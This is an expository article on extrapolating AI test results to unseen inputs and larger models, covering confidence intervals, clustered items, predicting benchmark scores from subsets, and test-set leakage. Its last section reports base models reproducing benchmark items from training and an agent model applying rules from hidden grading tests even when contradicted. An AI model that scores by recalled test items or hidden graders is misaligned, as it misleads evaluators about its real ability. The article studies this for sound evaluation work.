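# Extrapolating evaluation results from fixed test sets to unseen inputs and larger models

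## What is concluded from a test result, and what can justify it

Evaluators run an AI model on a set of questions or tasks and grade its answers. The set is nearly always tiny compared with what the model will meet in use. Most readers of the result want to know how the model will do on other questions, on longer tasks or over millions of uses, or how a larger model of the same kind would do. Extrapolation means using the graded answers to draw conclusions about cases that nobody graded. Exam designers, clinical statisticians and philosophers of science worked on versions of this problem long before language models existed, and AI researchers now borrow from all of them.

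A small case is enough to show the difficulty. A tester gives a language model 500 pairs of three-digit numbers, and the model adds all 500 correctly. There are 810,000 such pairs (900 × 900), so the test covered about 0.06% of them. Somebody might now conclude any of the following:

- The model will almost always add other three-digit pairs correctly.
- It adds every three-digit pair correctly.
- It adds thirty-digit numbers.
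- It will not fail in a million uses.
- A model ten times larger will do at least as well.

In conversation, people express all five claims as "the model can add", but each claim needs a different further premise before the 500 correct answers support it.

Extending the result to other three-digit pairs requires a premise about how the tester picked the 500. If the tester drew them at random from all 810,000, and later pairs are drawn the same way, then a model that gets 1% of pairs wrong had less than a 1% chance of answering all 500 correctly (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007). If the tester typed in whatever pairs came to mind, that calculation doesn't apply.

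Passing a test on randomly drawn pairs does not show that a model is right on every pair. A model that is wrong on exactly 100 of the 810,000 pairs would pass about 94% of the time. Testing all 810,000 is feasible here, and would show whether the model is right on every pair if it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Otherwise, concluding that it is right on every pair requires some reason to think that a model that makes any errors makes many.

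The claim about thirty-digit numbers needs a premise about length, and test results count against the obvious one, that length makes no difference. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that the largest version of Minerva, a model for quantitative problems, got over 80% of ten-digit additions right but only somewhat over 20% of eighteen-digit ones. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that worked without a calculator or code, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

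A model that makes one error per thousand uses has about a 61% chance of passing a 500-pair test without an error, but it would make around a thousand errors in a million uses. For a 90% chance of no errors in a million independent uses, its error rate must be no higher than about one in ten million.

When a smaller and a larger model both get perfect scores, the test can't show whether the larger one is better or worse. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how models add, found that the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA 3 both scored 100% on simple addition with small numbers. "At least as well" is also ambiguous, because a larger model can do better overall and still fail problems that a smaller one solves. Of 216 problems that only one of the two smaller Minerva models solved, the 62-billion-parameter model solved 201 and the 8-billion-parameter model solved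 15.

### The terms

An item is one test question, prompt or task, together with the rule that grades the answer. The rule is part of the item because it can change the result. Bie and colleagues accepted a response if any number in it was right. When the correct sum was 1234, "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct, but "1 234", with a space, counted as wrong.

The test set is the finite collection of items used to measure the model, and the score is the average result over a set of items, usually the share the model got right. The target population is every input that the conclusion should cover, along with how often each occurs. People tend to forget the frequencies, but changing them can change which of two models is better. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) compares two small models on a benchmark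 of formatting instructions. Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7B succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama therefore scores higher in any population with more than about 53% easy questions, and Mistral scores higher below that.

A score on the test set can differ from the score on the target population for two reasons. Sampling error is the difference due to chance in which items the tester drew. Shift is a difference between the inputs tested and the inputs in the target population, and adding more items from the same source does not reduce it. Even a change of wording can be a shift. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes models of the GPT-4 era that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed on "Add 3913 and 92", then got it right when the user wrote "3913 + 92 =".

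Finally, "model" has to include the trained weights, the prompt that the developer wraps around each question, the available tools, and the sampling settings, which control how random the answers are. Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers far more accurately with code execution than without it, because it usually wrote a short Python script. With code execution, its remaining errors came when it skipped the script or miscopied the output. For extrapolation, the two setups count as different models, and a score for one is weak evidence about the other.

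### Writing the claim down

Testers can avoid much of the confusion by writing out the conclusion before running the test, and several groups have proposed templates for this. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, use one line: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Binette and Reiter adapt a longer template from clinical trials that also covers how the evaluators obtained and labelled the data and how they combined the results into one number. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds the period for which the claim should hold. Most of the items in these templates fit under four headings: population, quantity, tolerance and model.

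The quantity takes some care. Write e(x) for the probability that the model answers input x wrongly, and p(x) for how often x occurs in the target population. Three quantities come up again and again:

- the average error, which is the sum of p(x)·e(x) over all inputs;
- the worst case, which is the largest e(x) anywhere in the population;
- the count of failures, either the number of inputs that the model gets wrong or the number of wrong answers over a stated number of uses.

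A model with a tiny average error can have the worst possible worst case, since one input that it always gets wrong is enough.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) uses the standard symbols ε and δ for the two parts of a tolerance. An evaluation meets the tolerance if its estimate lies within ε of the true quantity with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, "within one percentage point, with 95% probability" means ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. For a yes-or-no claim, the tester states a threshold and the accepted chance of wrongly declaring that the model meets it.

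In this form the five conclusions no longer look alike. The error limits are examples; a tester would set them to suit the use.

| Conclusion | Population | Quantity and limit | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other three-digit pairs | All 810,000 pairs, equally likely | Average error below 1% | The one tested |
| Every three-digit pair | The same 810,000 pairs | No input with a wrong answer | The one tested |
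| Thirty-digit numbers | All pairs of thirty-digit numbers, equally likely | Average error below 1% | The one tested |
| A million uses | Addition requests as customers write them | No wrong answer in 1,000,000 requests | The one tested, with the customers' prompt and tools |
| A larger model | All 810,000 pairs, equally likely | Average error no higher than the smaller model's | Ten times the parameters, same prompt and tools |

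The population should be specified beforehand because afterwards it is easy to settle on whichever one makes the result look good. Test inputs can also come from the wrong population by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a team that wants to know how often a search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use. If the team takes its inputs from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output, it will greatly overestimate the rate.

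Even a plain benchmark score can support conclusions about different populations of questions. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Some pairs of models in NIST's data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

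"Arithmetic ability" is harder to fit into the table than any of the five conclusions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that more abstract conclusions rest on stronger conditions, which need more evidence and can fail in more ways. That seems right, and it's a good reason to make a narrower claim when one is enough.

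### Why some premise is always needed

Suppose a second model stores the 500 pairs on which the first scored 500 out of 500, along with their sums. It returns the stored sum for those pairs and the correct sum plus one for any other pair. The two models produce identical test results, but if the original can add, they disagree on every input outside the test. The results therefore give no reason to favour one over the other. Anyone who favours the original is relying on a premise from outside the results, such as knowledge of how developers train language models.

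The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with emeralds. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Reynolds applies this to benchmarks, where many descriptions of what a model has learned agree on all the graded items but differ on the next one.

Nobody deploys a model with a table of stored sums, but a model could plausibly use other methods that differ from correct addition. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that language models, which write a sum from left to right, use only the next column to determine whether to carry. That isn't enough for 147 + 255, because the tens add up to 9 and the hundreds digit therefore depends on the units. A model that assumed no carry whenever the tens add up to 9 would write 302 instead of 402.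 It would be wrong on at least 4.5% of three-digit pairs, so a test of 500 random pairs would almost certainly reveal the error.

Suppose a model decided whether to carry into a column by looking only at the three columns to its right, and assumed no carry when the digits in each of them added up to 9. It would be right on all 810,000 three-digit pairs, so even testing every pair would not distinguish it from a model that adds properly. But it would fail on 1234 + 8766, and on about one in eighty random thirty-digit pairs.

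*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that ordinary training, repeated with the same procedure and data, can produce models that score equally well on held-out items but behave differently in a new domain. These differences come from arbitrary choices made in training.

### Three kinds of justification

Random sampling requires the fewest assumptions. Wu and colleagues point out that its validity depends only on how the test inputs are drawn, not on any assumption about the model. The stored-sums model doesn't undermine this method, because its builder had to know the test pairs in advance, and it would fail on a fresh random draw. However, the conclusion covers only average performance over the population the tester drew from, within a confidence interval.

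However, the error on a single item must have a limit, as it does in right-or-wrong grading. Binette and Reiter show what can happen without one, using two methods for predicting Californian house prices. They trained both on random samples of 2,000 districts and compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each district in turn serves as the test item. The worse method scored better 75% of the time, because it made enormous errors on a few unusual districts that the samples usually missed.

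A second justification is a proof based on something the tester knows about the model or the task that ties untested inputs to tested ones. Wu and colleagues mention parity functions, which take a string of bits and indicate whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. So if a model is known to compute *some* parity function, but it is the wrong one, the model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. Passing is therefore strong evidence that the model is correct on every input.

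Addition also has helpful structure. If a model applied the same rule to every column, using only the two digits and the incoming carry, then testing 200 cases (10 × 10 × 2) would be enough to determine whether it can add numbers of any length. But it is hard to establish that a model works this way. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, apparently because it reads digits in groups of three. A model that used one rule for all columns would not show this pattern. Without some such knowledge of how a model works, extrapolation is hard to justify, since Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests cannot in general certify the absence of failures, even for models of limited size.

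Most claims about longer inputs and larger models rest on an empirical regularity that has held over a known range. The best-known examples are scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data. Bie and colleagues give a smaller example, for addition. They call a column a close carry if it adds up to 9 or 10, where a carry is easiest to get wrong, and assume the model gets each one wrong with the same probability p. The model then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a three-digit sum has 0.6 on average and a thirty-digit sum has 6. If p is 0.1%, the model would fail on roughly 0.06% of three-digit sums and 0.6% of thirty-digit sums.

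The formula matched the pattern of carry errors well for some models and less well for others. It does not cover errors in which the model shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding, and these made up most of the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who fitted p on short numbers and extrapolated to longer ones would have been far too optimistic about both models. The only support for a regularity is the cases in which it has held, so those cases have to include the kind of extrapolation the tester wants to make.

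Many conclusions take more than one step, and justifying each step does not justify the whole. The claim about a million uses extrapolates from the tester's prompts to the customers' wording, and from 500 items to a million. Reynolds gives an invented legal example. A model answers 90% of questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. Multiplying the two percentages does not give the share of sound memos, because the questions came with their texts, which left the search untested, and the lawyers checked only for fabricated citations. If the search missed a controlling precedent on 20% of requests, a fifth of the finished memos would be defective, even though both percentages were accurate.

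## New items from the same source: sampling error and small subsets

The best-founded extrapolation is from a random sample of items to the population it was drawn from. Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 randomly drawn items correctly, a score of 90%. Because of sampling error, its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over the whole population, is probably not exactly 90%. A confidence interval gives a range for the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true accuracy in 95% of repeated draws.

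### From a score to an interval

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's score and the true accuracy. For items graded right or wrong, testers estimate it as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. With 450 correct out of 500, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. Averages of many independent results roughly follow a normal distribution, in which 95% of values fall within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. This gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 90% plus or minus 2.6 points. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

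In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this calculation for language-model tests and suggests printing the standard error next to every score. For items with partial credit, the variance of the item scores replaces s(1 − s). Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula for partial credit too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

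Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the normal formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Small tests are increasingly common because good items are expensive. A set of 510 annotated contracts cost about $2 million. MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and the AIME mathematics contest has 15 problems.

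A simulation checked the formula by giving simulated models of known accuracy many random tests and counting how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items the percentage was lower. The formula also fails when measured accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it gives an upper limit of 104.6%, and when every answer is correct, it gives an interval of zero width.

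The Wilson interval avoids this by using a different standard error for each candidate value of the true accuracy. It contains every value θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. Solving for θ, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Clopper and Pearson's exact interval (1934) uses no approximation. It contains every θ for which a result at least as high as the observed one and a result at least as low each have at least a 2.5% chance.

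| Method | 450 correct out of 500 | 19 correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 87.4% to 92.6% | 85.4% to 104.6% |
| Wilson | 87.1% to 92.3% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| Exact | 87.0% to 92.5% | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| Hoeffding's bound | 83.9% to 96.1% | 64.6% to 100% |

With 500 items the first three methods barely differ, so the choice among them matters mainly for small tests and for scores close to 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova recommend the Wilson interval over the exact interval, which is wider than necessary and contains the true accuracy more often than its stated level. They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which assumes at the start that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Given that assumption, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, which is how many readers wrongly interpret a confidence interval. The Bayesian interval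 is almost the same as the Wilson interval here. Standard software calculates both, so there is little reason to use the normal formula for right-or-wrong items.

### What Hoeffding's bound buys

The last row of the table comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If every item score lies between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n independent scores differs from the true average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% gives t = √(ln(40)/(2n)), which is 6.1 points for 500 items. The width shrinks with the square root of n, as before, but doesn't depend on the score.

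Hoeffding's interval is wider, but it comes from an analytic bound that holds for any number of items and any pattern of scores between 0 and 1. For right-or-wrong items, the exact interval is a better choice because it gives the same guarantee at less than half the width. Hoeffding's interval is more useful when items allow partial credit. Suppose a model scores exactly 0.9 on each of 20 tasks. The scores have no spread, so the normal formula gives an interval of zero width. But the model might score 0 on 5% of the tasks in the population and 0.9 on the rest, which would make the true average 85.5%. A sample of 20 would miss all the zeros about 36% of the time. Hoeffding's interval, at plus or minus 30 points, would still contain the true average.

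A tester can also use the bound to choose the number of items before knowing how the model will score. The bound requires 18,445 items for any model to come within one percentage point of the true accuracy with 95% probability. The normal formula requires about 3,460 for a model that turns out to be 90% accurate.

### Items that share a passage

All these formulas assume that the tester drew the items independently. Many reading tests instead ask several questions about each passage. A model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so a fifth question on the same passage adds less information than the first.

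If each passage has m questions, and the scores on any two of them have correlation r, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Suppose the 500 items are 100 passages with five questions each, and r is 0.5. The factor is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the test is only as informative as 500/3, or about 167, independent items, and the interval widens from ±2.6 points to ±4.6. If the questions on a passage were always all answered correctly or all answered incorrectly, the test would be only as informative as 100 independent items.

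Miller's clustered standard error estimates the effect of this correlation from the results. For every pair of items from the same passage, the tester multiplies the two items' differences from the average score. The tester then sums these products, counting each pair twice, and divides by n². Adding this to the square of the ordinary standard error gives the square of the clustered one. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, against 0.44 by the ordinary formula. It was about three times as large, so the test had roughly 1,000 effective items. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and by the same calculation its 2,500 items amount to about 700 effective items.

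Paraphrases of a question form clusters too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles them by repeatedly resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, and using the spread of the resulting averages as the error. But no correction of this kind works well with only a handful of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, the clustered normal formula still gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model in which each passage had its own accuracy gave intervals of the right width at every test size.

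### Several runs of the same item

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Miller splits the variance of the score into two parts, one from the sampling of items and one from the randomness of the answers. Averaging K runs of each item divides the second part by K but doesn't change the first.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The choice of items then contributes 1/12 to the variance, and randomness in the model's answers contributes 1/6. With 500 items, running each item once gives an interval of plus or minus 4.4 points, and running each six times narrows it to 2.9. Even unlimited runs would narrow it only to 2.5, because the test would still have just 500 items.

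A tester who pooled the 3,000 answers from six runs as if they were independent would report plus or minus 1.8 points, which is far too narrow. The runs of one item are a cluster, just like questions on one passage. (*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, attributes Miller's threefold ratio to repeated runs. Miller measured it on questions that share a passage.)

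Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove randomness. At that setting the model always gives its most probable answer, so on true-or-false questions every chance of success above one half becomes 1 and every chance below becomes 0. If the questions vary evenly in difficulty, the total variance stays at 1/4, but all of it now comes from the choice of items, so repeated runs can't reduce it. The average can also change. If the chances of success range evenly from one third to 1, their average is 67%, but the model scores 75% at temperature zero. For questions that the model answers in its first word, without writing out any reasoning first, a better method is to record the probability it gives to the right answer, which removes the randomness without changing the model.

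### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model takes the same 500 items and gets 435 right, or 87%. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the first model leads by 3 points, plus or minus 4.0, so its lead could easily be due to chance.

Comparing the models item by item gives a more precise estimate. Suppose both models are right on 425 items, both are wrong on 40, only the first is right on 25, and only the second is right on 10. The 465 items on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. Calculating the standard error from the per-item differences gives 3 points plus or minus 2.3, and the interval no longer includes zero. Pairing helps whenever the two models tend to miss the same items, which Miller expects even of unrelated models, and it requires only that the item-level results be kept.

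Tests still need to be larger than many people assume. Miller calculates that a paired test needs 969 items to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. This assumes no randomness in the answers and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' item scores. But Miller uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference, when that correlation gives 1/12, so the answer should be about 730. With one randomly sampled answer per item, and the same spread of difficulty as in the example of repeated runs, the requirement rises to about 3,600. Miller's rule of thumb that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions is therefore reasonable only if testers run each item several times.

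Ranking many models by testing each pair can also produce false differences. Six models make 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would still find 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes fitting a single statistical model to all the scores instead of testing the pairs one by one.

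*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, accurate confidence intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

### Benchmarks that nobody sampled

Miller assumes in his formulas that the questions were drawn at random from a much larger population, which he calls "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". The population is sometimes real, as when a tester draws random pairs of three-digit numbers or a company draws random requests from its customer logs. But most benchmark developers collect or commission whatever questions they can and keep the ones they judge suitable. Because those questions were not drawn at random, the 95% confidence level is not guaranteed.

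The interval then mainly concerns what NIST calls generalized accuracy, the accuracy on similar questions. It shows roughly how much the score might have changed if the same people had produced a different 500 questions in the same way. This helps in judging whether a one-point lead is meaningful. However, the population consists of the questions these people would have written and kept, which may not closely resemble the work the benchmark is named after.

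In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 says that a model that scores 90% on a benchmark can rarely do 90% of the tasks the benchmark is meant to represent, partly because benchmark authors favour tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check automatically. Suppose the benchmark leaves out 40% of the real tasks because they are too hard to check, and the model succeeds on 60% of those. Its success rate over all the real tasks is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, far below the interval. The interval for a hand-picked benchmark is therefore a minimum for the uncertainty, because it doesn't include any shift between the benchmark and the real tasks.

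### Predicting a full score from a few items

Testers do draw a real random sample when they run a model on randomly chosen items from a benchmark to estimate its score on the whole. They usually do this to save computing time. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) mentions 4,200 hours of processor time for one large model on a single collection of tests, and developers would like to test every intermediate version of a model during training. But small random samples give imprecise estimates. If a model gets 41 out of 50 items right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 69% to 90%.

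Several groups have tried to predict a new model's full benchmark score more accurately from the same 50 answers by using the results of earlier models. They start from a table that records which benchmark items each earlier model got right. The new model answers only a subset of the items, and a formula fitted to the table predicts its full score from those answers. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) notes that previous methods of this kind need item-level results for all the earlier models on the same items. These methods therefore can't use results from developers who publish only total scores.

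One approach tests the new model only on anchor items, each of which stands in for a group of items. A clustering program groups items that the same earlier models got right, and the tester keeps the most typical item of each group as its anchor. Say a benchmark of 500 items falls into groups of 250, 150 and 100. If the new model gets the first two anchors right and the third wrong, its predicted score is (250 + 150)/500 = 80%. Real applications use many more groups.

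Item response theory, which comes from school and university exam design, gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−(aθ − b))). The tester estimates a and b for every item from the earlier models' results, then finds the θ that best fits the new model's answers on the subset. With a = 1, a model of ability 2 has an 88% chance on an item with b = 0 and a 27% chance on one with b = 3. The predicted score is the average over all items, using the model's actual results on the subset and its estimated chances on the rest.

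The theory assumes that once the model's ability is known, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that real items violate this assumption, so each extra item adds less precision than the theory implies.

Regression doesn't use item response theory. Instead, a program gives each item in the subset a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of the earlier models' results best matches their full scores. The tester then applies the same weights to the new model's results. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 items for each new model. When the earlier and new models were drawn at random from the same pool, regression on a random subset cut the average error by 37% compared with averaging the results on that subset. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best raised the reduction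 only to 42%, and the leading method based on item response theory achieved a 30% reduction. They concluded that it matters little which items the tester picks.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, disagree. Their method, mRMR++, adds items one at a time, favouring those whose results help predict the full score without duplicating items already in the subset. It then fits a regression that also uses pairs of items. With results from 30 earlier models and a tenth of the items, its typical error was 1.9 points, compared with 2.3 for the best of 10,000 random subsets with the same kind of regression and 3.5 for the plain average of a random subset. A random sample would need more than a quarter of the benchmark to match mRMR++'s error.

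### New models that are better than the earlier ones

These results apply to new models that resemble the earlier ones, but the people who most want to test on a small subset often have a model that is better than any before it. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao tested that case in an appendix to the same study (May 2026), using seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with results for 448 models. For each benchmark, they ranked the models by true score, fitted every method on 30 models from the bottom 50% or the bottom 70%, and predicted the scores of the top 30%.

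The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points, with a tenth of the items in each subset.

| Method | Earlier models similar to new ones | Earlier models from bottom 70% | Earlier models from bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Anchor items | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Item response theory combined with anchors | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
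| Plain random average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Random sample with correction (AIPW) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The method with the smallest error on similar models was off by 11 points on better ones. The plain random average's error hardly changed, and it beat every other method except AIPW, which also uses a random sample. The random average's lead over item response theory is small enough to be due to chance. It was more clearly ahead at ranking the new models, where it put 12% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 24% for mRMR++.

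The failure is easiest to see with items that no earlier model could solve. Suppose a benchmark of 500 items has 200 of these, and the new model can solve 120 of them. Clustering puts all 200 in one group because their earlier results are identical, so the new model gets credit for all or none of them, depending on its result on a single anchor. Regression also fails, because an item that every earlier model failed can't help explain why some of them scored higher than others. The item gets a weight of zero, and the new model gets no credit for solving it.

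The errors of mRMR++ also look more like a common offset than like scatter. If errors are normally distributed around zero, their average size is about 80% of their root mean square, as it was on similar models. On the better models it was 93%, as one would expect if most predictions missed in the same direction by a similar amount. The method underpredicted the strongest models even in the main experiment, and the paper advises against using such subsets for models much better or worse than the earlier ones.

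A model from an unfamiliar developer seems less of a problem. The error of mRMR++ stayed at 1.9 points when a whole family of models, such as all the Qwen models, was held out and the rest were used for fitting.

Zhang and colleagues had reported the same failure a year earlier. None of the existing methods consistently beat a random average when the new models were more accurate than the earlier ones. The two studies are not fully independent, because the later one reused leaderboard data that Zhang and colleagues had processed. But Zhang and colleagues also saw the problem on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, when they fitted the methods on models below 80% accuracy and used them to predict the scores of more accurate models. The methods have worked well for intermediate versions of a model within a known range of scores, but poorly for new models that might set a record.

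### Why the corrected random sample survives

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting, a technique from other areas of statistics that Zhang and colleagues adapted to benchmarks. It works like this:

1. Draw a random subset of the items and run the new model on it.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the new model's result on an item from the earlier models' results on that item. The fit uses only the items in the subset.
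3. Apply the formula to every item in the benchmark.
4. Take the new model's score on the subset, add the average prediction over the whole benchmark, and subtract the average prediction over the subset.

Suppose the new model gets 41 of 50 random items right, or 82%. The predictions average 82% on those 50 items and 85% on all 500, because the sample happened to include a higher proportion of items that earlier models found hard. Adding the 3-point difference to the observed score gives an estimate of 82 + (85 − 82) = 85%.

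The earlier models only correct for an unlucky draw. If the formula's predictions were 20 points too low on every item, the two averages would be 62% and 65%, and the correction would still be 3 points. If the earlier results didn't help predict the new model's results, the fitted formula would predict nearly the same value for every item, and the correction would be close to zero, leaving the plain average over the random subset. In both cases the estimate is based on a random draw, so it approaches the true full score as the subset grows, even if the new model is very different from the old ones. mRMR++ and anchor items lack this safeguard because the average score on a deliberately chosen subset isn't generally an estimate of the full score.

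A random subset can still be unrepresentative by chance, though, and some testers draw one subset and use it for every later model. *HoloCosm* (2026) repeated random selection with ten draws on three benchmarks and found that the quality of the subsets varied substantially. Reusing a subset keeps comparisons between models paired, but if the subset is too easy, every model's score will be too high.

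AIPW is safer but gives up most of the savings. On similar models its error was 3.0 points, well above the 1.9 points of mRMR++. On better models its error was 3.6 points, compared with 3.8 for the plain average. That difference is within the margin of error in the 2026 study, although Zhang and colleagues found a small but consistent gain across their benchmarks. If the 0.2-point difference is real, it is about the same improvement as running the new model on a random 11% of the benchmark instead of 10%.

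## Test items that have leaked, been reused or are faulty

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which items the tester drew. It rests on the assumptions that the model has not seen those items before, that nobody chose the model because it did well on them, and that the grader marks answers correctly. When any of these assumptions fails, the true accuracy can lie well outside the interval. Using more items reduces only the error that comes from choosing a model by its score.

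### Leaked items

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in some population, and a test contains 500 of them. If 30% of the test problems leaked into the training data and the model learned their answers, it will score about 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. The 95% interval of plus or minus 3.9 points excludes the true accuracy of 60%. A larger test with the same share of leaked problems would have a narrower interval, still centered near 72%.

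Developers train models on much of the public web, and people have copied benchmark items to many sites, so leakage is hard to rule out. Researchers have often relied on indirect signs of it, such as a model predicting the text of test items unusually well or completing a question from its first half. But a model can predict easy text well without having memorised it, and it can infer much of a question's second half from the first.

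*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reported stronger evidence from base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples and a question, then cut off the output after the answer. Qin and colleagues let the output run to its length limit and compared it with the rest of the test set. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or passage that came with it, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, and excluded items that appeared in the prompt.

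Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the items in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, together with their reference programs. In one output it answered problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, including the original's misspelling "examble". It could hardly have done this without training on the test. ERNIE also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science), 80% of GSM8K (school mathematics) and 35% of GPQA (graduate-level science). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA or GPQA.

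A model can produce a complete match for a test item that has not leaked. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other. All four models in the study reproduced 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, and the study does not treat those matches as leakage. A test may also have leaked even when a model reproduces little of it. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval, with more tests and rewritten reference programs. ERNIE reproduced only 6% of it under the strict rule, though it had clearly seen most of the problems.

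Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

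ERNIE drops from first place to last when the items it reproduced are counted as wrong. The 16.6 points it loses do not measure how much it gained from leakage, because it might have solved many of those items anyway. Its HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7% because it reproduced all but six of the 164 problems, and it solved those six as well. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it scored about 92% on the items it reproduced and 86% on the others. That suggests a modest gain from recall, unless it had also seen some of the others but did not reproduce them. The recalculated score would be a lower limit on what it would score without leakage if the search had found every leaked item. Neither the original nor the recalculated average shows how ERNIE would do on new problems.

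Grading rules can leak too. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents tasks to complete on a computer and grades them with hidden tests. Qin and colleagues summarise a technical report by Schaeffer and Räuker (November 2026, not peer reviewed), which found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the investigators edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still applied the old rule.

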